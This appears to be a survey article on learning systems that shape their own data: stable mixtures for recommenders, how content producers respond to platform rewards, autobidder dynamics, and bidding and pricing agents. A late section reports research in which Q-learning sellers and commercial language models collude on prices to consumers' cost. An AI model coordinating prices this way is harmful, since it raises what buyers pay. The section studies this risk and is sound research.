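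The proof compares learner i's deployed models with any fixed alternative. Averaged over the record, the difference in expected loss has two parts. The first is the difference on the observations the learner collected, which is at most its regret divided by T. The second is sampling error, and because each observation is a fair draw from the data that the current models produce, this error averages zero even though each model depends on earlier draws. The proof needs nothing else, because no-regret guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the learner's model, and a population that reacts to the models can't be worse than such an opponent.

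Several ordinary methods qualify if the losses are convex. One is gradient descent with steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round. Another is refitting to the whole history, if every observation's loss has enough curvature. Farina and Perdomo also extend the idea to data that depend on every earlier model, as when users keep habits from last year's recommendations. The deployed models' average loss is then no higher than any fixed model's would have been on the same data, apart from an error that vanishes over time.

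Chaos at a constant learning rate doesn't contradict this, because exponentiated gradient with a fixed rate isn't guaranteed to bring average regret down to zero. In the simulation above, the average loss was 645, while a fixed model of 0.7 would have had a loss of 623 on the same data, so the learners' regret was about 22 a round. A rate of 0.05/√t would fall below the limit for 14 units of influence by the third round. But a learner whose steps keep shrinking responds more and more slowly to real changes, which gives companies a reason to keep the rate constant.

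### How much a stable mixture guarantees

Even when regret is low, the learners can be doing themselves much more damage than it measures. In the simulation, the swings raised the average loss by 171, but only 22 of that counted as regret. Regret compares models on existing data, so it doesn't include the benefit of the steadier data that the fixed alternative would have produced. For the same reason, a stable mixture need not be a Nash equilibrium.

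A stable record also doesn't mean that the current models have settled. Suppose the two runaway platforms start at 1 minute and refit to their whole logs. After 1,000 retrainings, they schedule about 10.5 minutes. The average squared error of their schedules has been about 2.1, and the best fixed schedule would have done no better, so the record is very close to a stable mixture. But the schedules are still rising, by about a minute each time the number of retrainings doubles.

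In practice, this delay would be enough, since the platforms would need over 200 billion retrainings to reach their cap of 60 minutes. The delay is this long because their factor of 1.05 is only just above the threshold. If the factor were 2, refitting to the whole log would bring them to the cap after 30 retrainings.

A single market can have many stable mixtures, including some that aren't settled in any ordinary sense. Farina and Perdomo give an example in a second paper, from September 2026, which we adapt here to minutes of viewing. Suppose users watch two thirds of whatever a platform schedules, up to a limit of 60 minutes. Retraining steadily shrinks the schedule to 0, the only single model that is stable. But scheduling 60 minutes on three quarters of visits and nothing on the rest is also exactly stable. Its average squared error is 300, the same as that of the best fixed schedule,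 30 minutes, on the same data. So an analyst who knows that a company's record will be a stable mixture still has to simulate the company's actual algorithm to find out which mixture to expect.

Users get no protection either. The runaway platforms have zero regret once they reach their 60-minute cap, because no shorter schedule would fit the resulting viewing better. A mixture of only the longest allowed schedules is therefore stable.

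Separate companies would also struggle to deploy a joint mixture deliberately. The mixture is a random choice among past rounds, so all the companies must pick the same round. If A redeployed its March models while B redeployed its June models, users would face a combination that may never have occurred, and the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

Finally, the guarantee can be very loose over realistic periods. For platform B with schedules limited to 60 minutes, the standard bound for refitting to the whole history allows an average regret of about 24 after 1,000 retrainings, which would take decades at a few dozen a year. The actual regret in the example was close to zero, but an analyst couldn't have known that from the theorem.

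### Reaching stability with fewer deployments

The September paper addresses how many deployments a single learner needs. Let d be the number of parameters and ε the acceptable error. Gradient descent on a convex loss needs about 1/ε² deployments, while the new method needs about d log(1/ε), ignoring constants and smaller factors. With 100 parameters and an error of 0.01, that is about 460 deployments instead of 10,000, and the advantage grows quickly as the acceptable error shrinks.

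The learner keeps a region of candidate models and deploys one near the middle. It collects a batch of data and calculates the slope of the loss, which gives the direction that would improve the fit to those data. It then discards the part of the region on the other side of the deployed model and repeats. Each cut removes a fixed share of the region's volume, so the number of deployments grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

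Because each cut comes from different data, the region may shrink to a point that isn't stable, whereas with ordinary data the last remaining region would contain the best model. The learner therefore uses all the models it tested instead of deploying that point. Once the region is small enough, no single alternative can beat every tested model by more than a small margin when each comparison uses the data that the tested model produced. A theorem about two-player games then implies that some weighted mixture of the tested models is nearly stable. The learner can calculate the weights without deploying anything else.

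In the cut-off example, the method amounts to repeatedly halving an interval. The forecaster first tries 0.5. The event happens, so the forecaster discards everything below 0.5 and tries 0.75. This time the event doesn't happen, so the forecaster discards everything above 0.75. The next trials are 0.625, 0.5625 and so on. After ten deployments, the forecaster can mix 0.5 and 0.501 in equal shares, which is within about 0.0005 of stable.

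Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can use many fewer deployments in the worst case when the tolerated error is small. They also show that the guarantee requires a convex loss. For at least one non-convex loss, every mixture is at least 0.25 from stable when losses range from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the neural networks behind most large recommenders.

When influence is weak, the learner doesn't need to keep randomising. The method produces a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture, and if retraining can't move two models further apart, the average of the models in that mixture is itself a stable model. This holds even when the factor by which retraining can multiply the distance between models is exactly 1, where the usual guarantee for retraining fails. When the factor is just below 1, plain retraining can take hundreds of rounds, while the number of deployments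 this method needs doesn't depend on how close the factor is to 1.

Farina and Perdomo leave extending their method to several learners as an open problem. The method assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so a test from an early round is still valid at the end. If a rival has retrained in the meantime, the early test reflects market conditions that have since changed.

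## Predicting what content producers make for recommenders

So far, the two video platforms have scheduled clips from a supply that never changes. On a real platform, people make the clips, and many of them watch their view counts and make more of whatever the recommender promotes. Their new clips change what users can choose from, which changes the log the recommender trains on next. To predict what the recommender will do, an analyst therefore also has to predict what the producers will make.

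New content can change a recommender for a long time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo's explanation is that users turned out to have a strong appetite for the promoted content. The campaign generated data that ordinary use would not have, and the recommender learned from it. Producers who move into a new style could have a similar effect without any campaign.

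Companies can test a new algorithm on a sample of users, but testing how producers will react is harder. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, point out that producers take time to adapt, and that a company can't easily put them in separate test groups without limiting who sees their work. Researchers have therefore turned to game theory for forecasts.

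### Two producers and two kinds of user

In these models, each video is a point in a space of features, such as how much sport or travel it contains. Users' tastes lie in the same space, and the recommender shows each user the closest match. A producer chooses the point that maximizes exposure minus the effort of making the video.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, give the example of a platform with many sports fans and fewer travel fans. We can solve this example by hand with invented numbers. Suppose there are 60 sports fans and 40 travel fans, and two producers who each make one kind of video at the same cost. Users watch only the kind they like. If both videos suit a user equally well or equally badly, the recommender picks one at random.

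Suppose first that producers earn money for each video watched. If both make sport, each gets 30 views. A producer who switches to travel gets 40, so they split, and then neither gains by switching. With 80 sports fans and 20 travel fans, however, switching to travel would cut a producer's views from 40 to 20, so both stay with sport. The producers split only if the minority is more than a third of the users.

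Now suppose that the platform pays producers for every recommendation it shows, watched or not. When both producers make sport, the travel fans see sport videos too, so each producer gets 50 showings and would get only 40 by switching to travel. Both producers therefore serve the majority, even if it is only slightly larger than the minority.

In the last column of the table, the platform pays by the minute, and travel fans watch for ten minutes while sports fans watch for one. Even with only 20 travel fans, two travel producers get 100 minutes each, more than the 80 either would get by switching to sport.

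| Sports fans and travel fans | Pay per video watched | Pay per recommendation shown | Pay per minute watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | One makes each kind | Both make sport | Both make travel |
| 80 and 20 | Both make sport | Both make sport | Both make travel |

In the first row, the same users and recommender lead to three different outcomes, so an analyst needs to know how the platform pays producers to forecast what they will make. The outcome also affects what the recommender can learn. If both producers make sport videos, the log contains no travel views, so the next model has no evidence that anyone wants travel videos.

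When the game predicts a split, it doesn't determine which producer will make travel, because the two are interchangeable. Whether they split at all depends on how they choose. If they start from sport and adjust in turn, one moves to travel and the other stays. If they react simultaneously to last month's views, both move to travel, get 20 views each, and return to sport the month after. If each chooses at random without knowing the other's choice, the equilibrium is for each to make sport with probability 0.8. They then both make sport 64% of the time and split 32% of the time, serving an average of 72 users instead of the 100 that a split would serve.

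### When producers never settle

With three kinds of content, there may be no fixed outcome. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, prove this with two producers who can each make any of three items for three users. The numbers below, which fit their construction, show how much each user likes each item.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
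|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Item 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the recommender always shows the better-liked item, item 2 wins two of the three users against item 1. Item 3 wins two against item 2, and item 1 wins two against item 3. As in rock, paper, scissors, one producer can always do better by switching. The game therefore has no *pure equilibrium*, in which every producer sticks to one item. It has only *mixed* equilibria, in which producers choose items at random.

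Showing items at random in proportion to how much the user likes them doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium in every market. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no recommender can guarantee one if it always shows something and meets some basic fairness conditions, such as treating equally liked items equally and favouring the best-liked one.

The proposed solution is a recommender that sometimes shows nothing. If a user's liking for the two items is a and b, where a is larger, it shows the better item with probability a − b/2, the other with probability b/2, and nothing otherwise. In the example, two producers with different items each expect 1.25 showings, and neither can gain by switching. But one visit in six produces no recommendation.

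Producers in this game care only about how often their items are shown, which can hurt users. In another of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's examples, a producer switches items and grows its audience from one user to two, but the three users' total satisfaction falls from 2.6 to 2.

### Whether producers specialise

Real producers can mix styles and spend more to make a better video, rather than choosing from a few fixed items. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) allows both. It represents a video as a list of numbers p, one per feature, and a user's tastes as a list u. The video's value to the user is the dot product u · p. The direction of p is the video's genre, and the length of p is its quality. In the paper's main examples, the cost of making a video is its quality raised to a power β, which is at least 1. The higher β is, the faster costs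 rise with quality.

Suppose half the users value only sport and half value only travel. A video worth 1 to a single group is a vector of length 1 and costs 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, a video worth 1 to both groups has length √2 and costs (√2) raised to the power β. Two separate videos cost 2, so the combined video costs less if β is below 2 and more if β is above 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in this example, there is an equilibrium in which every producer makes the same mixed genre if β is at most 2. They also prove that if β is above 2, producers make several genres in every equilibrium where they all follow the same random strategy.

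If the two groups' tastes overlap, a mixed video pleases both more easily and the threshold is higher. For two equal groups whose taste lists are at an angle θ, it is

threshold for β = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

The formula gives 2 at 90 degrees and 4 at 60 degrees. It doesn't include the number of producers, so new entrants alone would not cause specialisation. An analyst could in principle estimate the angle from the recommender's user data, but would also need to know how fast producers' costs rise, which is much harder to find.

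This kind of forecast covers the whole market, not individual producers. The model has no pure equilibrium, because a producer tied with a rival could always win by making a slightly better video. With two equal groups and a finite number of producers, each producer chooses what to make at random, and an equilibrium has either one genre or infinitely many. Producers make no profit when they all share one genre, but can when they specialise, because each genre then has less competition.

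### How the recommender's settings change the answer

Hron and colleagues found that a recommender that explores more, by showing items partly at random, hurts niche producers. In their model all videos have the same quality, and the chance of showing a video grows with e^(u · p/τ). When the *temperature* τ is close to zero, the recommender nearly always shows the best match. At high temperatures its choice is almost random, and an approximate equilibrium exists in which every producer aims at the average user.

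The earlier example, with 60 sports fans, 40 travel fans and producers paid per video watched, shows why. If the recommender picks at random between the two videos on 60% of visits, a lone travel producer reaches only 70% of the travel fans and gets 28 views. It would get 30 by making sport videos alongside the other producer, so it would switch, and the producers would no longer split between the two topics. The random picks send some travel fans to sport videos, which they won't watch, and the sports fans sent to the travel producer in return don't watch its video.

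Hron and colleagues also adapted their model to audit recommenders before launch. They trained recommenders on ratings from 943 users of the film site MovieLens and listening data from 13,698 users of the music service LastFM. Then 10 or 100 simulated producers adjusted their content step by step to gain exposure. At a temperature of 1, the producers made similar content on both datasets, as predicted. At 0.01 and 0.1, their content varied more. On MovieLens, where 71% of users are men, recommenders that used 50 features instead of 3 gave producers more incentive to make content aimed at men.

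The audit assumes that producers know the recommender perfectly and can place their content anywhere. The simulated outcomes are also only approximately stable when producers make small changes to their content, so a producer might still gain from a large change.

Exploration may affect how much producers make as well as what they make. According to *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024), stronger exploration lowers users' short-term satisfaction but leads creators to post more often. A platform that explores more to encourage posting could therefore end up with more videos but less variety among them.

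*Regularisation* is another setting with side effects. Engineers use it to stop a recommender from following noise in its data, but it also makes personalisation cruder. In the simulations of *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), when creators could follow trends, the amount of regularisation that was best for users was always lower if creators reacted to the recommender. In a market of niches, their reactions made no clear difference. Engineers who tune a recommender on a fixed catalogue may therefore regularise too much for one whose creators react.

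### How much users lose

Yao and colleagues derive a lower bound on users' total satisfaction. In their model, the recommender knows how relevant each item is and shows each user the K most relevant. The user picks one, partly for reasons the recommender can't predict. Producers earn in proportion to the satisfaction they provide, and learn from experience using any no-regret algorithm. In the long run, users get more than half of the highest total satisfaction that any set of content could give them, even if producers keep changing what they make.

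The main step in the proof is that a producer always earns at least as much as it adds to users' total satisfaction. If producers neglected a valuable group of users, one of them could serve that group and earn at least as much as the satisfaction this added. Producers with no regret have no such gains left to make, so the satisfaction users miss can't exceed what they already get.

Longer recommendation lists improve the guarantee slowly. When users' choices are slightly random, the guarantee rises from 50% of the best total with one recommendation to 54% with five. Simulated markets did better than the guarantee. With five producers, the worst of ten markets reached 58% of the best total with one recommendation and 70% with five.

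The guarantee no longer holds if producers are paid by exposure. In the market of 60 sports fans and 40 travel fans, serving everyone would give 460 minutes of viewing. If producers are paid per minute watched, both make travel videos, and viewing totals 400 minutes, or 87% of the best total. If they are paid per recommendation, both make sports videos, and viewing totals 60 minutes, or 13%. That 13% would fall to 1.5% if travel fans would watch for 100 minutes instead of ten. Yao and colleagues prove that this share can get arbitrarily close to zero. They note that platforms use both kinds of reward, often paying new creators by exposure and established ones by engagement.

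### Clickbait alongside quality

Rewarding engagement works in that model because engagement and satisfaction are the same thing. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, separate them. A video has some quality q and some clickbait b, and both raise engagement. In a simple version of their model,

engagement = q + b

benefit to the user = 1 + q − b

cost to the producer = q + γb

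The 1 is a user's benefit from a video made with no effort. The unit cost of clickbait, γ, is below 1, so clickbait is a cheaper way to raise engagement than quality. But users leave if their benefit is negative, so once the amount of clickbait, b, reaches 1, a producer has to add a unit of quality for each further unit of clickbait. As a result, the videos with the most clickbait also have the most quality.

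Making clickbait more expensive can make videos worse. Suppose winning the recommendation is worth 1, so no producer spends more than 1. If clickbait is free, the most engaging video a producer can afford has 2 units of clickbait and 1 of quality. If clickbait costs 0.5 per unit, that video has 1.33 units of clickbait and 0.33 of quality, because the producer needs less quality to make up for the clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users tolerate clickbait equally, the average quality of what they consume also falls as clickbait gets more expensive.

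Both of these videos give the user a benefit of 0. If the recommender chose at random among acceptable videos, producers would have no reason to put in any effort, and users would get the benefit of 1 from a video made without effort. Once producers have adapted, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. But a platform can't simply switch to ranking by quality, because its logs don't record quality directly.

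Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between clickbait and quality in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed for tweets in their feeds. They used anger as a proxy for clickbait and the number of favourites as a proxy for quality. Angrier tweets had more favourites, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The correlation was not significant for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. Favourites are also a doubtful measure of quality, because people may favourite a tweet for its anger, which would produce the same correlation without any extra effort by the author.

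### Learning by trial, and generative tools

Producers rarely know enough to calculate a best response. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) describes a more realistic producer, who tries a small variation and keeps it if the reward goes up. The paper proves that noisy rewards slow this learning.

Suppose a change to a video's style would raise its average views from 1,000 to 1,020. If chance moves each result by about 10 views (one standard deviation), the producer sees an improvement 92% of the time. If chance moves it by about 100 views, the producer sees one only 56% of the time. Small producers, whose views vary most from one video to the next, may therefore follow a change in the recommender much more slowly than large ones. Producers who take only small steps can also get stuck. A sports producer who adds a few minutes of travel may lose sports fans before winning any travel fans, and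 so never discover that a travel channel would do better.

Generative models let creators try out content with less effort, and they change which content is worth making. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) analyses a market in which every creator can use such a model or work by hand. At equilibrium, no creator strictly prefers to work by hand, although some may be indifferent. The equilibrium mix of content always differs from the mix a perfectly trained model would reproduce, whatever bonus the platform pays within the type of scheme the paper considers.

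Whether a generative tool increases or reduces variety depends on what it does well. Suppose two producers serve the market of 60 sports fans and 40 travel fans, and making a video costs the revenue from 15 views. A producer who makes travel videos earns the revenue from 25 views after costs. Switching to sport would mean sharing the sports fans equally with the other producer and earning only 15, so one makes sport and the other makes travel. If a tool makes sport videos free to produce but leaves the cost of travel videos unchanged, switching to sport earns 30, and both producers make sport. A tool that is best at common styles can therefore reduce variety even though nobody's costs have gone up.

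Such effects will be hard to measure in the field, because platforms often change several things at once. PPC Land's *YouTube creators report drops in Shorts viewership after September algorithm change* reports that YouTube launched a tool that edits raw footage into short videos in October 2025, the month after the apparent ranking change. A simple comparison of videos from before and after that autumn would mix the effects of the tool with those of the ranking change.

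### What producers did when the rewards changed

The best-known case of producers changing their content is Facebook's ranking overhaul of 2018. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that the new system gave a post one point for a like and 30 for a significant comment. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage, which attracted comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. The estimate had no control group, and parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their tone. But it is consistent with what BuzzFeed's chief executive complained about, that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

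A study of YouTube gives better evidence that the reward rule affects specialisation. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) uses a rule that allowed more advertising breaks in videos over ten minutes long, together with a tool for placing breaks that YouTube launched in November 2015. Data on more than 15,000 German YouTubers and a million videos show that producers who could add breaks cut their mainstream content by about 20 percentage points and moved towards niches. Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers treat advertising as a price. A producer with many close rivals loses viewers by adding more of it, whereas one in a niche has more freedom to do so. When the amount of advertising is fixed, producers have less reason to make content that differs from their rivals'.

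Randomised experiments have mostly measured how much people produce, and the average response is small. Hu, Huang and Zhang's *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* analyses a 2022 experiment in which an Asian short-video platform ranked some creators' videos higher. Small creators in the boosted group got 265.65% more exposure than those in the control group but made only 5.87% more videos, with no loss of quality. In a separate test, the platform hid half of small creators' videos from some viewers, and those viewers watched 0.33% more on average. A recommender that learns only from total watching time would therefore tend to show small creators less, and they would probably make slightly fewer videos. This would be worse for the most active viewers, who watched less when the videos were hidden.

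Producers differ widely in how strongly they respond to engagement. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a Twitter experiment with 4.9 million users, in which one extra like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on the platform over two weeks. For the most responsive 1%, the increase was more than two minutes. Users also posted more. Srinivasan (2023) found a much stronger response on Reddit and TikTok when a post went viral, with producers more than doubling their output for the next month. A forecast of supply may therefore depend on a small group of producers whom an average would miss.

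These experiments don't show what would happen if a platform boosted everyone. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that raising every post's score equally would leave the order unchanged. Producers compete for the same attention, so part of what one producer gains in a test is taken from others.

When a change affects every producer on a platform, researchers have to measure the reaction by comparing the platform before and after. *When Rankings Get Fair* (Zou, 2026) does this for Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site that in December 2014 made its ranking depend less on accumulated popularity. After the change, questions received more answers and creators posted more each week, although other events at the time could have contributed. Upvotes also grew faster than bookmarks, which Zou treats as the steadier sign of quality. An upvote had become a weaker sign that an answer was good,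 so a ranking system trained on upvotes would have had more data but less information in each vote.

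## Predicting how competitors settle when each sees only the customers it wins

A company that competes for customers sees outcomes only for the customers it wins, so its log is narrower than that of a site like Zhihu, which records every vote its users cast. An advertiser learns what clicks are worth from the auctions it won, a lender learns who repays from the applicants who took its loans, and a video service learns people's tastes from those who joined. Rivals' models affect which customers a company wins, so each company's model filters the data the others train on.

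Seeing only the customers it wins can mislead a company whose model is right on average. Suppose a click is worth $1 to each of two advertisers, but each one's model estimates $0.80 or $1.20 with equal chance. Each bids its estimate, the higher bid wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner's estimate is $0.80 only if both are low, so winning estimates average $1.10, and the first advertiser's log shows an overestimate of 10%. Its engineers scale down all its estimates to correct for this. It now wins only when its own estimate is high and its rival's is low, and its winning estimates are still 9% too high. After a second correction, its estimates are $0.67 and $1.00. The log now shows no error, because the advertiser wins only with the $1.00 estimate. Retraining therefore stops changing the model, even though its estimates are 17% too low on average and the advertiser wins a quarter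 of the auctions instead of half. The overestimate in the rival's log has also fallen from 10% to 7%, although the rival's model hasn't changed.

### From click prediction to automated bids

A search ad passes through several models before anyone sees it. Bottou and colleagues explain that Bing scores each ad by multiplying its bid by a model's estimate of the chance of a click, then charges the advertiser, for each click, the smallest bid that would have kept the ad's place. If an ad's estimated chance of a click is 10% and the next-ranked ad has a score of $0.06, the advertiser pays $0.60 per click. If the estimate falls to 8%, the price rises to $0.75, even though neither the advertiser nor its rivals have changed anything.

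A more accurate click model can therefore make the system worse. Bottou and colleagues consider using the top ad's click estimate to improve the estimate for the ad below it. On searches by people who intend to buy, this would probably lower the second ad's estimate. More second ads would then miss the minimum score for the main column and move to the sidebar, which fewer users notice. The search engine would probably lose clicks and money, even before advertisers changed their bids.

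Many advertisers now let a program, called an *autobidder*, bid for them. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an advertiser that wants as many purchases as possible at no more than $2 each. The autobidder predicts which clicks will lead to purchases, forecasts how many clicks each bid will win and at what price, and adjusts its bids to meet the target. The paper analyzes only the bid adjustment and assumes that the predictions are perfect.

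### Two shops and their autobidders

In one of their examples, a shoe shop and a bicycle shop both bid for two ads, one shown on running searches and one on cycling searches. The shoe shop values the running ad at 2 and the cycling ad at 1, and the bicycle shop has the opposite values. These values account for each shop's target, so a shop meets its target if it pays no more in total than the total value of the ads it wins. Each ad is sold in a *second-price* auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

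Each autobidder multiplies both of its shop's values by the same multiplier, which is at least 1. It can bid above value because the surplus from cheap wins covers the loss on expensive ones. The autobidder raises the multiplier when the shop has a surplus and lowers it when the shop overpays. In the original model the multiplier changes continuously, but in the table it changes each round by half the surplus.

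As long as each shop wins its favourite ad, which it values at 2, it pays a price equal to its rival's multiplier, so its surplus is 2 minus that multiplier.

| Round | Shoe shop's multiplier | Bicycle shop's multiplier | Shoe shop's surplus | Bicycle shop's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.23 | 1.55 | 0.45 | −0.23 |
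| 5 | 2.45 | 1.44 | 0.56 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 2.73 | 1.21 | −0.64 | 0.00 |

By the sixth round the shoe shop bids 2.73 for the cycling ad and the bicycle shop only 2.43, so the shoe shop wins both ads. Two rounds later, the bicycle shop's multiplier is close to 1 and the shoe shop pays almost exactly what the ads are worth to it. The bicycle shop wins no ads and pays nothing, so its autobidder has no reason to change its bids.

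If both multipliers had started equal, they would have settled at 2, with each shop winning its favourite ad. The total value and the auctioneer's revenue would each have been 4 instead of 3. But any small difference at the start grows until one shop wins every ad. If the bicycle shop's autobidder also had to learn what clicks are worth, it would now be getting no new data.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two autobidders always settle if there are many small items and the multipliers stay bounded, but three may never settle. Suppose each ad has one bidder that values it highly and another that values it less, whose bid sets the price. When the first bidder raises its multiplier, the second has to pay more and lowers its own. The third then pays less and raises its multiplier, which makes the first pay more and lower its multiplier again. In simulations, rings of three or five bidders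 cycled indefinitely, while a ring of four settled with high and low multipliers alternating around the ring. Advertisers still meet their targets on average in the long run, because a lasting surplus or deficit would push the multiplier out of bounds.

Changing the auction rule can stop the cycling. In a *first-price* auction, the winner pays its own bid. Any multiplier above 1 loses money on every win, so all the multipliers settle at 1 in any market. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated blends of the two rules in a market of six bidders, and the bids settled when the weight on the second-highest bid was below about 85%. However, scaling every bid by the same factor is not necessarily the best strategy in a first-price auction, so advertisers might replace their autobidders after such a change.

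Some second-price markets are even harder to forecast. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that autobidders can behave chaotically. This can happen with only two bidders and two items if the bidders adjust in large enough steps. They also cite earlier proofs that, under closely related bidding rules, advertisers together get at least half of the highest possible value even if their bids never settle. An auctioneer could therefore have a fair idea of the total value without being able to predict which advertiser will win.

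### Programs that learn which bids pay

Other bidding programs have no spending target and learn which bids bring the most profit. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, study no-regret programs, mainly *multiplicative weights*, which is more likely to choose a bid the more that bid would have earned in past auctions. They note that studies of large advertising datasets have found real bids consistent with no-regret learning.

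In a second-price auction, the textbook advice is to bid what the item is worth to you. If one bidder values it at 1 and the other at 0.5, the first should win and pay 0.5. In the simulation, the first bidder won almost every auction but paid only about 0.27 on average. Once the first bidder had learned to bid above 0.5, the second lost no matter what it bid. Bidding 0.5 earned the second bidder no more than bidding 0.1, so its program got no feedback favoring the higher bid.

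This gives advertisers a reason to enter false values into their own programs. An advertiser that values the item at 0.4 always loses to a rival at 0.5 if it enters its true value. If it enters 1, it wins and pays about 0.27, a gain of 0.13 per auction. In first-price auctions with the same kind of program, the stronger bidder won and paid about 0.5, so the advertiser gained nothing by entering a false value.

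Low regret alone does not guarantee that price. Suppose two bidders who both value the item at 1 always make the same bid as each other, dividing their time equally among 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each wins half the auctions and earns 0.271 on average. The best fixed bid against this pattern would earn about 0.27, so neither bidder has any regret, although the average price is only 0.46. Some no-regret programs would reach this pattern, but Kolumbus and Nisan prove that many common ones would not, provided their bids settle into a fixed distribution.

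Lying can have larger effects when a page has two ad positions. In a first-price auction where the lower position gets half as many clicks, the auctioneer received 31% of the total value when both advertisers entered their true values, but only 11% when each entered the value that served it best given the other's entry.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found almost the opposite ranking of the two auctions. Their bidders used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of what each bid earns now and later, usually picks the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. The two bidders both valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95. Across 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, the average price was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price ones.

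The low prices come from what each program can learn from its own bids. Suppose both bid 0.20 in a first-price auction for an item worth 1 to each. Each wins half the time and earns 0.40 on average. One tries 0.25, wins every time and earns 0.75, until the other follows. Both then earn 0.375 on average, which is less than either has recorded for bidding 0.20, so both are likely to go back down. A bidder that has jumped too high can also earn more by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. In a second-price auction, it would gain nothing by doing this, because the winner pays the same however far it outbids its rival.

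Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. When they started second-price bidders at low bids, the bids still rose to the competitive level if the programs explored enough. Limiting the programs to small changes in their bids made little difference. Adding bidders raised first-price revenue, but prices stayed below the competitive level.

Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won did restore competition. With that information, a program can calculate what every bid would have earned, including those it didn't make. It stops returning to a bid of 0.20 once it calculates that 0.20 now earns nothing against a rival's 0.25. Google began giving buyers this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price rule.

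This also helps reconcile the two papers. Multiplicative weights in its usual form compares every possible bid, and Q-learning bids just as competitively in first-price auctions once it has the same information. The second-price results differ partly because Kolumbus and Nisan gave their bidders unequal values. With equal values, a losing bidder can win at a profit by bidding more, so it keeps pushing up the price. An analyst who knows only the auction rule could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

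### Learning rules that keep prices high

The same question arises when programs set prices instead of bids. In a simulation by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning sellers typically raised their profits about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although nobody had designed them to collude. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) identifies a broad class of learning rules that can't collude in the same kind of market.

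The condition is that a program almost never uses an option that another option has beaten in nearly every past round. Suppose two sellers each have a unit cost of $1 and can charge up to $3, and each buyer picks one of them, usually the cheaper. If both charge $3, each earns an average of $1 per buyer in the market. Suppose also that buyers are sensitive enough to price that a seller who cuts to $2.50 attracts 73% of them. That seller then earns $1.10 per buyer in the market. Charging $2.50 earns more than charging $3 whatever the rival charges, so both programs eventually stop charging $3. They then drop the highest remaining prices for the same reason, until both charge close to the competitive price of $2.

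The class includes multiplicative weights and many other standard rules, even when the program also uses the last prices charged. It excludes Q-learning, which counts future profit. Q-learning can learn that a price cut today leads to a price war tomorrow, and so keep a price that earns less today. Nisan and Zerah regard this exclusion as the main limit of their result, since cleverer programs will also count future profit. They also prove that low regret alone doesn't rule out collusion in this setting either.

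Experiments with language models support the view that the learning rule matters. Researchers had already reported that commercial language models can collude on price. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) trained a language model to set prices by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely if they earned more in past trials. In the main test, the model showed no collusion in any of 48 situations. A simple Q-learner did show collusion on the same test, so the paper attributes the difference to the learning rule rather than the market.

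Such coordination can lower advertising bids as well as raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies Q-learning sellers that set both. The sellers can learn to keep their bids low, and in some markets the savings on advertising bring consumer prices below what they would be under full competition. In other markets, consumers pay more. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that simulated power suppliers kept outcomes above the competitive level, particularly when network limits restricted where power could flow.

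### Two banks

A lender's terms affect which borrowers end up in its competitors' data. If two banks both charge 10%, they might share the borrowers who qualify at both, but if one cuts its rate to 9.9%, it gets all of them. A tiny change in one bank's model can therefore cause a large change in both banks' data, so the tests based on sensitivity can't show that such a market will settle.

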